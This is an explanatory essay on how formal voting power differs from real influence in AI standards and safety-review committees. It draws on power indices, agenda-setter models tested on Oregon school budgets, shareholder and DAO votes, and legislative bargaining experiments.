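# Formal Votes and Actual Influence in AI Standards and Safety-Review Committees

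## What a vote gives a committee member, and what it leaves out

Committees write most of the technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and some AI companies have committees that review new systems for safety before release. Both kinds of committee decide by voting, or vote only when discussion fails. Researchers have studied committee voting mathematically since the 1940s, and found early on that a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to how often that member's vote changes the outcome. A vote also comes late in the process, after somebody has written the text.

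Suppose a committee of five has to adopt a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous requests. Each member has one vote, and three votes are enough. One member, an engineer at a company that sells such models, drafts the test and sets the pass mark at 90 per cent of requests refused. Two others would prefer 99 per cent, but the chair allows no amendments, and if the draft fails there will be no test until next year, so they join the other three in voting yes.

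All five members decided that the committee would adopt a test, but the engineer mostly decided that the pass mark would be 90. The two strict members disliked that mark but voted for it because they preferred a weak test to no test. If a rejection had left an older test with a pass mark of 95 in force, they would have voted no, and the engineer would have needed the votes of both remaining members.

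*Formal voting power* is how often a member's vote can change whether a proposal passes, given the voting rule alone. *Realised influence* is how much a member's presence or preferences actually changed what the committee decided. According to *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the field by Felsenthal and Machover (2004), the sociologist James Coleman made nearly the same distinction in 1971, contrasting "formal power, as given by a constitution" with the power that shows in behaviour.

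Some powers over a committee's decisions are separate from the vote. The *proposal right* is the right to put a text to the vote, and an *agenda setter* is a person or body that holds this right alone, or nearly so. *Gatekeeping* is the power to keep a matter from reaching a vote. A *veto* is the power to block a proposal single-handedly. A member with a veto and no proposal right could have blocked the 90 per cent test but could not have proposed a 99 per cent test in its place.

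The *default*, also called the status quo or the reversion point, is what holds if the members reject the proposal. The engineer's committee held a *take-it-or-leave-it vote*, or closed rule, in which members may accept or reject a text but not amend it. If the possible pass marks are placed on a scale, each member's *ideal point* is the mark that member likes best. In a take-it-or-leave-it vote, members have to choose between the proposal and the default, however far both are from their ideal points. A bad default therefore helps whoever writes the proposal. This is the central idea of the single-proposer model that economists tested on school budgets in Oregon.

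Standards committees write definitions, requirements and test methods, while a company's safety-review committee examines particular systems or the company's own precautions. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts draft the standards. *National standards bodies*, which cast their countries' votes in international and European standardisation, then vote on the drafts. The aim is *consensus*, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, but not necessarily unanimity. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but EU law can give it more force. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that standards organisations write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, following it counts as meeting the law (the *presumption of conformity*). Providers of high-risk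 AI systems will rely mainly on such standards to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). A safety-review committee may advise, approve or halt, depending on its charter, and its vote generally binds the company only as far as the company's own rules and contracts provide. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to allocate responsibility, though not necessarily votes, for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

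### Measuring formal voting power

In some bodies, members' votes carry different weights, so even formal power has to be calculated. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the standard definitions. A *weighted voting game* has a set $N$ of $n$ members, a weight $w_i$ for each member $i$, and a *quota* $q$, the number or share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. A coalition is any set of members who vote the same way, and it is a *winning coalition* if its weights add up to at least $q$. The function $v(S)$ equals 1 if coalition $S$ is winning and 0 if it is losing.

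A *power index* is a number that measures formal voting power from the weights and the quota. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist with a training in mathematics, devised the first of the two standard ones in 1946. Other researchers forgot it, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The Penrose-Banzhaf index of member $i$ is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

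The bracket equals 1 when member $i$ turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. There are $2^{n-1}$ coalitions that $i$ could join, so the index is the fraction of them in which $i$ changes the outcome. It is also the probability that $i$'s vote changes the outcome if every other member votes by flipping a fair coin.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published the other index in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Here the members declare their support one after another, in random order. The *pivotal voter* is the member whose consent turns a losing proposal into a winning one, and a member's index is the fraction of all orders in which that member is pivotal:

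$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $s$ is the number of members in $S$. The factor in front of the bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Napel suggests thinking of the keenest supporters as going first. The pivotal voter is then the least enthusiastic of the members whose support the proposal needs, and so the one most likely to extract concessions.

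One member can have twice another's weight but no more formal power. Suppose members A, B and C have weights 4, 3 and 2, and the quota is 5. Any two of them can pass a proposal. Each member could join four coalitions (the empty one, either of the other two members alone, or both together) and changes the outcome in the two where exactly one other member has said yes, so $\beta=2/4$ for everybody. The second member to support a proposal is always pivotal here, and each member comes second in two of the six possible orders, so $\phi=1/3$ for everybody.

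If the quota rises to 6, B and C can no longer pass a proposal with their combined 5 votes. A makes the difference when joining B, C or both, so A's Penrose-Banzhaf index is 3/4. B makes the difference only when joining A alone, since A and C can already pass the proposal without B. B's index is therefore 1/4, and the same reasoning gives C 1/4. Dividing each index by their sum, 5/4, gives shares of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. For the Shapley-Shubik index, B is pivotal in the order ABC, C in ACB, and A in BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. A's index is therefore 4/6, and B and C have 1/6 each.

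Going on up to unanimity gives this:

| Quota | Winning coalitions | Penrose-Banzhaf index (A, B, C) | The same as shares | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 6 | AB, AC, ABC | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 7 | AB, ABC | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 8 or 9 | ABC | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

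At a quota of 7, C still casts 22 per cent of the votes but can never change the outcome. Theorists call such a member a dummy. Weight and power can also differ under simple majority, as in Banzhaf's example of five representatives with 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes, reproduced in *Voting Power* (Das and Rezek, 2018). Their relative powers are 7, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the second representative's extra vote adds no power.

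Shares can be misleading. The first and last rows of the table have identical shares, even though each member makes the difference half as often under unanimity as at a quota of 5. Coleman's two measures help explain this. The power to prevent action is the probability that a member's vote is critical, given that the proposal passes. Under unanimity it is 1 for everyone, because everyone has a veto. The power to initiate action is the same probability given that the proposal fails, and under unanimity it is only 1/7. The word "initiate" is slightly unfortunate, since the measure concerns turning a failing vote into a passing one, not who may write the proposal.

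The two indices also rest on different ideas of power. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) distinguish influence over whether a proposal passes from a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. They think the Penrose-Banzhaf index measures the first, and they take the second to be the idea behind the Shapley-Shubik index. A safety test also applies to the people who voted against it and is not a prize for the winners to divide, so the Penrose-Banzhaf index looks like the better fit for most standards work.

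Napel, however, gives a reading of the Shapley-Shubik index that does not depend on a prize. Suppose the members' ideal points lie along a line and a simple majority decides. Then only the ideal point of the member in the (weighted) middle can survive every rival proposal. The index gives each member's chance of being in that position, provided that all the ideal points are drawn independently from the same distribution. This reading is attractive for a question like a pass mark, but it assumes that somebody can put the rival proposals to the vote. In the engineer's committee nobody could propose 95 or 99, so the member in the middle had no way to bring the result to that member's ideal point.

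Both indices leave out members' actual preferences by design, because they describe a voting rule before anyone knows what the issues will be. Napel grants that shared interests, rhetorical skill and personal friendships may far outweigh the effect of the rule in any particular decision. The indices do better over many possible issues. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) found that the traditional ones approximate voting success in weighted committees well. This supports using them to design a committee much more than using them to explain why a particular standard came out as it did. The indices also take the proposal as given. Researchers later built measures that count proposal rights, but disagreed about those measures in the case of the Council of the European Union.

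### Luck and decisiveness

Counting how often each member ends up on the winning side does not measure power, because a member can win by luck. The political philosopher Brian Barry made this argument in 1980, and Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is the chance that you get what you want without trying, decisiveness is how much trying raises that chance, and success is the sum of the two. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful. For Barry, power depends on how much opposition an actor can overcome.

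When all members flip coins, luck is 1/2 and decisiveness is half the Penrose-Banzhaf index. In the example with a quota of 6, B is on the winning side 5/8 of the time, of which 1/2 is luck and 1/8 is decisiveness. At a quota of 7, C is a dummy. If C always agrees with A while A and B still flip coins, C loses only when A says yes and B says no, so C wins three times out of four. C won just as often at a quota of 5, when C's vote counted for as much as anyone's, but here C's decisiveness is zero and all of the success is luck.

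Correlation between votes and results therefore needs careful handling. In *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004) define a voter's "effect" as the probability that the proposal passes when the voter says yes, minus the probability that it passes when the voter says no. In the case just described, C has an effect of 1/2 but no voting power. Häggström and colleagues point out that a large effect can arise in different ways. A voter may back whichever side the polls favour, which nobody would call influence. An observer with no vote may also be good at persuading the committee, which most people would call influence. The size of the effect does not show which of these is happening.

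The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to "systematic luck", in which some groups regularly get what they want without acting because of how society is organised. Lukes and Haglund's deeper objection is that chance cannot plausibly explain a recurring match between interests and outcomes, and that calling it luck hides the choices that produced it. If a developer never lobbies a standards committee but always likes the drafts, because the drafters come from firms with the same business, the developer is lucky on Barry's definitions. But someone chose the drafters and could have chosen others, so Lukes and Haglund seem right that the explanation should not stop at luck. Dowding does offer a usable test, since only a powerful group will be able to respond when somebody challenges its interests. Contested drafts are therefore better evidence of whether a developer has power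 than a long run of drafts it likes.

### Power over the agenda

Some issues are never contested because they never come up. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) made this point in reply to political scientists who studied power by looking at who won concrete decisions. Its main example was Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven that roughly measured a person's influence by how often they successfully initiated important policies or vetoed other people's. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that this captures one face of power, but argued that people also exercise power by sustaining values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public view. When they do this well, no decision on any specific issue will reveal it. A follow-up, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963), called this practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues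 "nondecision-making." A safety committee whose terms of reference cover how to test a model, but not whether to release it, could vote freely for years without addressing the question its members care about most.

One of Bachrach and Baratz's disagreements with Dahl applies almost unchanged to safety review. Dahl concluded that a citizens' commission in New Haven was virtually powerless because it never initiated or vetoed any of Mayor Lee's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might as plausibly have been so powerful that "Lee ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". Conversely, they wrote in 1963 that a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like has a perfect record but can hardly claim power over Congress on that account. They called this the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term they took from the political scientist Carl Friedrich.

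So a company committee that approves every release may be a rubber stamp, or staff may be fixing or shelving anything they expect it to refuse. Its voting record will look the same either way. Dahl's side also argued, fairly, that claims about hidden power need testing against concrete cases, since it is easy to say of any committee that "they would have objected". Anyone who claims that a committee exerted influence by anticipation ought to be able to name a proposal that its author changed or dropped, and show what the author wanted beforehand. That takes early drafts and working papers, which outsiders often cannot get. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission for more transparency in how standards organisations develop the harmonised standards for AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around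 development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

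## School budgets in Oregon: one proposer and voters who can only accept or reject

School budgets in Oregon are easier to study than most committee decisions because the proposal, the default and the vote were all public. Under a system that dated from 1916, a district could levy a set amount of property tax, its *tax base*, without a vote, and that amount could grow by 6 per cent a year. A school board that wanted more had to hold a referendum on a figure it chose. Voters could accept or reject the figure but not propose another. If they rejected it, the district had only its tax base and outside money such as state aid, which in many places was too little to keep the schools open. As late as 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts had no tax base and had to seek voters' approval for a levy every year, according to Education Week (1989).

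Some districts did close their schools. In November 1981 voters in Estacada rejected a $2.9 million tax increase by 1,784 votes to 1,635, and the superintendent shut the schools three days later, according to Education Week's *Oregon County Closes Schools Indefinitely* (1981). Voters in Sandy rejected a levy by 35 votes in 1985, and the schools there also closed within three days. The board then called an emergency election on exactly the same request. In the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985), Verne Duncan, the state superintendent, said boards used to win these votes because they could always tell people that "if you don't vote for the levy, we're going to close the schools".

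### One proposal against the default

The usual theory of majority voting in the 1970s assumed that rival candidates or motions compete until the outcome settles on what the median voter, the one in the middle, most prefers. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines what happens when only one person or body can make a proposal.

A simple version of their model needs three points on a scale: the proposer's ideal point $s$, the pivotal voter's ideal point $m$ and the default $q$. Assume that the voter dislikes an outcome more the further it lies from $m$, equally in both directions, and votes yes when indifferent. The voter then accepts a proposal $x$ exactly when it is at least as close to $m$ as the default is:

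$$|x-m|\le|q-m|$$

The acceptable proposals form an interval centred on $m$, with the default at one end. The proposer, who knows all this, picks the point in the interval nearest to $s$. If $s$ is below $m$, that point is

$$x^*=\max\big(s,\;m-|q-m|\big)$$

Suppose a committee has to decide how strict a safety test should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The proposer wants 20 and the pivotal voter wants 60.

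| Default | Distance from the voter's ideal point | Proposals the voter accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 to 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 to 70 | 50 |
| 70 | 10 | 50 to 70 | 50 |
| 90 | 30 | 30 to 90 | 30 |

With a default of 50, the proposer wants a weaker test, but the voter rejects anything below 50, so nothing changes. With a default of 70, the voter will go as low as 50, so the proposer asks for 50. A default of 90 is so much worse for the voter that they will accept 30. With a default of 10, both want a stricter test, but the proposer offers only 20 and the voter cannot propose a higher number.

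For every point the default moves away from 60, the proposer can move the result one point closer to 20, the level it prefers. A very strict default can therefore produce a very weak test. For example, a default of 100 would lead to a result of 20. Someone who wanted the strictest possible result and could choose only the default, not the proposal, should set the default at 60.

In the school case, the proposer wants as much money as possible and the default is usually too low for the voters, so the formula becomes $x^*=2m-q$. If the pivotal voter would like to spend $1,000 per pupil and the default is $800, the board can get $1,200. If the default is $600, the board can get $1,400. Romer and Rosenthal proved, without assuming that voters equally dislike budgets above and below their ideal, that as long as the default is below the median voter's ideal budget, lowering the default never reduces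 the budget that voters approve and may increase it.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if the board can levy some tax without their approval, because that makes the threat of closure less severe. They applied the same reasoning to "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before the US Congress that would have made agencies justify their programmes from scratch every five years. If the agency still writes the proposal and Congress is unwilling to let the programme end, a default of zero helps the agency.

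The pivotal voter need not be the median voter. Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of three voters and a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge with the most expensive new one a majority will approve. Which voter is pivotal depends on the quality of the old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a new one that all three voters consider too expensive.

### What the Oregon data showed

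If proposals competed freely, the default would not affect the budget, so the natural test is to compare districts with different defaults. In the real elections, boards did not know who would turn out to vote, and a board that lost could try again, up to eight times in some years. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extended the model to include both complications. A board that is unsure only about turnout, and whose voters do not look ahead, should first propose a high budget in the hope of a favorable turnout, then lower it after each defeat.

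Romer and Rosenthal's 1982 study of Oregon spending found that adding the default significantly improved an equation based on the median voter alone. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) then estimated proposals and votes together for 111 districts that held budget referendums in 1971, covering up to three rounds per district. They accounted for family income, the household tax cost of an extra dollar per pupil, and pupils per family.

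They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to stay open. Boards whose default was just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than boards just above it, which is consistent with a closure threat. But above $211, proposals rose by nearly 2 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in the default. The basic model predicts that they fall, though uncertain turnout makes either direction possible. On these estimates, a district with a default of about $430 would have asked for as much as a similar district that faced closure. The evidence is therefore good for the threat of closure but weak for the smooth trade-off in the formula.

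The voting results fitted the model better. In an average district, a board that asked for $50 per pupil too much could expect a yes vote of 44.6 per cent on the first ballot, compared with 53.5 per cent if it had judged the amount correctly.

State aid also had a large effect on proposed spending, one that had little to do with the right to propose. The aid averaged $229 per pupil, and voters behaved as if almost none of it existed. Ladha and colleagues estimated that its presence raised proposed spending by about 30 per cent, twice the effect of the closure threat. The two effects are connected, because voters who overlook state aid also think the default is worse than it is. If voters had fully known about the aid, nearly every district would have been above the closure level. A proposer can thus gain from voters' mistaken belief that the default is terrible, and has little reason to correct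 it.

Repeat elections fit the theory less well. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Of the 42 boards that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 per cent. Many won despite making little or no cut. Ladha and colleagues suspected that turnout explained this, and pointed to a Michigan district that Daniel Rubinfeld had surveyed, where a budget failed and then passed unchanged after more women with school-age children came to vote. Voters probably also fear closure more when it is only a few weeks away.

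Oregon voters may also have learned to bargain. In May 1984 they approved only 15 of 105 levies. A state official quoted in Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984) said residents tended to vote no the first time so that districts would trim their budgets. Voters who never look ahead would be unlikely to do this.

Other researchers attributed more influence to voters' wishes. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986. They related spending to characteristics of the median voter, but also found that decisions by boards and administrators were important. How much voters' wishes matter may depend on the size of the district. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 districts in New York and found that large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer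 to what the median voter wanted.

The best evidence came when Oregon changed the default. Voters had rejected a "safety net" for schools in the 1970s, by 252,061 votes to 112,570, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985). In May 1987 they approved one that let a district that lost its referendum continue to levy the amount voters had last approved, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*. By mid-September, 37 districts had fallen back on it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987). *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, compares the two regimes and finds that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse. Because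 the boards kept their sole right to propose throughout, this comparison is much closer to an experiment on the default than a comparison of rich and poor districts in a single year would be. However, the change came to the whole state at once, so other events of the late 1980s could account for part of the difference.

### A proposer who does not know what the voter wants

In the basic model, the proposer knows exactly how much the voter will accept. Suppose instead that the proposer doesn't know whether the voter's ideal point is 40 or 70. The default is 0 and the proposer wants 100. A voter at 40 will accept anything up to 80, and a voter at 70 will accept 100. The proposer could offer 80, which either voter would accept, or offer a choice between 40 and 100. Given the choice, a voter at 40 picks 40, while a voter at 70 is equally far from both options and can be expected to take 100.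 If the proposer's satisfaction falls evenly with distance from 100, offering the choice is better than offering 80 whenever the chance of facing a voter at 70 is above two-thirds.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden studied the general problem in 2021 and found that, under some conditions, the proposer does best with "interval delegation", letting the voter choose anything within a range. The proposer's uncertainty then gives the voter some say over the content, even though the voter has no right to propose.

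A proposer who cannot offer a menu may be able to get nearly the same result by making several proposals in turn. Starting high and coming down gains the proposer nothing over the safe offer of 80, because a patient voter at 70 will expect the lower offer and wait for it. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) describes a better order, called leapfrogging. The proposer first offers slightly less than 40, which a voter at 40 accepts. A refusal reveals that the voter is at 70, and the proposer can then credibly insist on 100. This works only if the voter expects the proposer to act this way. The same game also has equilibria (sets of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which the proposer compromises quickly and the voter does well.

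### Several votes in a row

The school model has one dimension, more money or less. When a decision has several dimensions, majority preferences can run in circles, and the order of votes begins to matter. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that in such settings an agenda setter can generally get from any default to any outcome, if voters judge each vote in isolation. An example from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, shows how. The setter has no vote and there are four options:

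| Person | Order of preference, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

The default is z. The setter proposes y, and voters 2 and 3 pass it. She then proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y. Finally she proposes w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. The committee ends with w, although all three voters prefer z.

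Shepsle and Weingast found in 1984 that voters who look ahead do better, at least if the setter has to announce the whole sequence of proposals beforehand. She can then reach only options that the default does not *cover*. Option z covers w if a majority prefers z to w and every option that beats z also beats w. Here the default, z, covers w, so the setter cannot get w and has to settle for x.

These limits assume that each new proposal runs against the winner of the previous vote. Ordeshook and Schwartz pointed out in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) that real agendas, including those of the US Congress, often work differently. When they allowed every type of agenda in common parliamentary use, the setter's influence grew again, even with voters who think ahead.

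Ali, Bernheim and colleagues dropped the other assumption, that the setter has to fix the sequence in advance. Their setter chooses each proposal after seeing the last result, and neither she nor the voters can commit to future choices. They found that, given enough rounds, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the default, if and only if the problem is *manipulable*. A problem is manipulable if, for every option except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. With a finite number of options and no ties in anyone's preferences, one round fewer than the number of options is enough.

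The four options above satisfy the condition, and three rounds are enough. In the last round, the setter proposes her favorite among the options that can beat the current default. A default of z would therefore lead to y, y to x, and x to w. With two rounds left, z would lead to x, and y would lead to w. In the first round, she proposes y against z. If the voters accept, they will end up with w, and if they refuse, they will end up with x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote yes. Both like z more than w, but neither can promise to keep voting for z in later rounds, when the setter will be able to offer one of them something else.

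The result fails when some option other than the setter's favourite is "unimprovable", meaning that no alternative pleases both her and a majority. This is usually the case on a single scale. In the test-strictness example, the setter wants to go down from 30 and the pivotal voter wants to go up, so a default of 90 still leads to 30 however many rounds there are. In the standard spatial model, such options almost never exist with three or more dimensions, but they generally do with one or two. A setter can therefore gain by bundling a simple question with others, even ones that nobody wanted to reopen. Side payments also make a problem manipulable, unless some voter has a veto.

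The result also depends on a known last round. Diermeier and Fong (2007), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, let the same setter keep proposing until there is nothing more she can pass, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their example, three people, including the setter, vote on how to divide ten dollars in whole dollars. The default is 3 for the setter, 3 for the second person and 4 for the third. If there is only one vote, the setter proposes 7, 3 and 0, and the second person agrees because he loses nothing. If she can propose again, the second person would risk losing his 3 dollars by agreeing, because she would next propose to take all ten and the third person, with nothing to lose, would not stop her. The second person therefore rejects any division that leaves the third with less than 3, and the setter has to accept 4, 3 and 3.

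So the voters protect each other out of self-interest, and the setter would be better off if she could promise never to make another proposal. The protection lasts only while everyone expects more rounds, since in a final vote nobody has a later round to fear. It also depends on what people expect of each other. In another draft of the paper, Diermeier and Fong (2008) found equilibria in which the setter chooses her partners at random and eventually takes almost everything, although these equilibria disappear if the legislature must first agree to discuss the matter.

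Together, the two models suggest that a setter wants several rounds and a firm deadline. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues write that she has an incentive to invent a deadline if there is none.

### Shareholders and token holders

Company votes offer field evidence on a much larger scale than school districts do. Management normally writes the proposals, and shareholders usually approve them by wide margins. Close votes are more informative because each side should win about half of them if neither can steer the result. Listokin (2008) and Bach and Metzger (2019) both found that management wins far more than half of the close votes.

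This has at least two possible explanations. A proposer who knows the voters well and asks for as much as they will accept should win narrowly and often, as in the Romer-Rosenthal model with full information. But management may also be able to follow the count and keep persuading shareholders until it has enough votes. In that case its advantage would come from running the campaign rather than from choosing the text or from how bad the outcome would be if the proposal failed.

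Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online organisations without managers, mostly in cryptocurrency finance. Their members can make proposals and vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from 2020 to 2023 on Snapshot, the main voting platform for DAOs. Options that the proposal's author voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. The share was 27.1 points higher for options that approved the proposal and 7.7 points higher for options listed first.

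Some of the author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. Where the author and others both voted, Balietti and colleagues found that removing the author's tokens reduced the advantage by about a third, from 45.6 to 29.7 points. The overall advantage was also smaller in the largest financial DAOs, where more money is at stake, at between 27 and 33 points.

Unlike an Oregon school board, these authors had no monopoly on proposals, so a member who disliked one could in principle write another. Less informed members may have followed the author's vote, which the ballot normally showed along with the running count. The authors may also have been following the members. Many DAOs discuss and revise proposals in online forums before the formal vote, and an author who has read the forum often knows which option will win.

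## Laboratory committees: do extra votes or the right to propose bring more?

Field data rarely show whether proposers win because they hold the right to propose or because they already know what will pass. In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose the proposer at random, give members unequal numbers of votes and keep everything else the same.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and they helped plan the meeting. They put the questions in an order meant to lead members, voting honestly at each step, to the fleet the two of them preferred, and the club chose it. This proves little by itself, since the club might have chosen that fleet anyway, so they also tested the technique on laboratory committees, using payments to give members known preferences. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they report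 that the order of questions could influence the laboratory committees' decisions.

### Dividing a sum of money

Most later experiments use a task from *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), by David Baron and John Ferejohn. An odd number of members have to divide a fixed sum. A random draw picks one member, who proposes a division for a take-it-or-leave-it vote. The draw and vote repeat until a majority accepts a proposal, and the same member can be drawn more than once. The *discount factor* $d$ is the fraction of the sum's value that remains after each failed vote, so the value stays the same if $d=1$ and halves each time if $d=0.5$.

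Here a rejected offer leads to another round instead of a known default, as in the Oregon model, so members have to compare each offer with what they expect to get later. Baron and Ferejohn looked for a *stationary equilibrium*, in which nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds.

Suppose there are three members with equal chances of proposing. At the start of any round all three have the same prospects, so each expects a third of whatever is left. Waiting a round is therefore worth $d/3$, and a member will accept any offer at least that good. The proposer needs only one more vote, so the cheapest course is to pay $d/3$ to one partner, give the third member nothing and keep

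$$1-\frac{d}{3}$$

Each member proposes a third of the time and is the chosen partner another third of the time, so the expected share is $\tfrac13(1-\tfrac d3)+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac d3=\tfrac13$, as assumed. If delay doesn't shrink the sum, the proposer keeps two-thirds and the partner gets one-third. If delay halves the sum, the proposer keeps five-sixths. The partner accepts so little because the next proposer might choose somebody else.

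Under majority rule with $n$ members, the proposer has to offer $d/n$ to each of $(n-1)/2$ other members for their votes. Under unanimity, the proposer in a committee of three would need both of the other votes and would keep only $1-2d/3$, which is the same share as each of the others gets if $d=1$.

Now suppose the same member, A, proposes in every round. All three votes still count the same, and the members still score equally on both power indices. But if B or C rejects an offer, they can only wait for another from A. If A picks B as partner with probability $p$, B's expected share $e$ must satisfy $e=p\,d\,e$, so $e$ is zero unless $p$ and $d$ both equal 1. If both equal 1, C never gets an offer and would vote for A's proposal in return for nothing, so A would switch to C. A keeps everything in either case.

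### How far proposal rights can go

Suppose A proposes half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, a case between an equal draw and a permanent proposer. If delay halves the sum, the same kind of calculation gives A an expected share of 3/7, and B and C 2/7 each. More generally, Kalandrakis (2006) proved in *Proposal Rights and Political Power* that under almost any voting rule, and for any division of the sum, some set of chances of proposing makes that division the members' expected shares in a stationary equilibrium.

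The voting rule only has to be *monotonic*, meaning that a winning coalition still wins if more members join it. The members may differ in how much they lose from delay. The other conditions come from the bargaining model: the members divide a fixed sum, care only about their own shares, get nothing if they never agree, and each have a fixed chance of proposing in every round. The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium with the chosen division exists, but the committee may have other equilibria too.

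Kalandrakis (2004), an earlier draft, has an example with a dictator, whose vote alone decides whether any proposal passes. The dictator's discount factor is 3/4, so if the dictator expects 1/9 of the sum, an offer of 1/12 is enough to win that vote. The other two members can then keep 11/12 when they propose. If the dictator proposes only one time in 33, the expected share is $\tfrac{1}{33}+\tfrac{32}{33}\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}=\tfrac19$, while the other two, whose votes never matter, expect 4/9 each. (The draft prints 1/36 for the dictator's chance of proposing, but its equations give 1/33.)

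The reverse doesn't hold, because if two members are equally likely to propose and members lose by delaying, no voting rule can give one of the two everything. Kalandrakis also stresses that voting rights still matter when each member's chance of proposing is fixed.

*Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) showed that if delay carries no penalty, any two of three members can pass a proposal and everyone has some chance of proposing, each member expects exactly a third, even if some propose more often than others. Members who propose often would want more in return for their votes, so others tend to leave them out. Expected shares are unequal only if somebody can never propose, so losing the right to propose entirely can matter more than proposing less often.

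Proposal rights may also be informal. Kalandrakis mentions cultures where nobody interrupts senior members, and student assemblies where the loudest and most eloquent speakers make most of the proposals.

### More votes, same bargaining power

Frechette and colleagues used the game to compare two theories of what extra votes are worth. In the Baron-Ferejohn model, extra votes matter only if they change which coalitions can win. Under Gamson's Law, which the sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961, members of a winning coalition divide its gains in proportion to the votes they bring.

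The participants, recruited at Ohio State University, divided $30 in groups of three. In some groups each person had 33 votes, while in others two people had 45 votes and the third had 9. In both cases any two members could pass a proposal, so all three had equal real bargaining power. Everyone entered a proposal, and the computer picked one for a vote. Each session had ten games eligible for payment, and participants were paid for one of them. There were 108 newcomers, and further sessions had 57 places for people who had played before.

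Gamson's Law predicts that a person with 45 votes will team up with the person with 9 and take five-sixths of the money. The Baron-Ferejohn model predicts that whoever proposes will take two-thirds. In experiments where delay was free, proposers took between 49 and 55 per cent in accepted proposals. When everyone had the same chance of proposing, extra votes brought newcomers a small advantage and experienced players practically none. Newcomers with 45 votes asked for 53 per cent on average and those with 9 votes for 48 per cent, while among experienced players these figures were 53 and 52 per cent.

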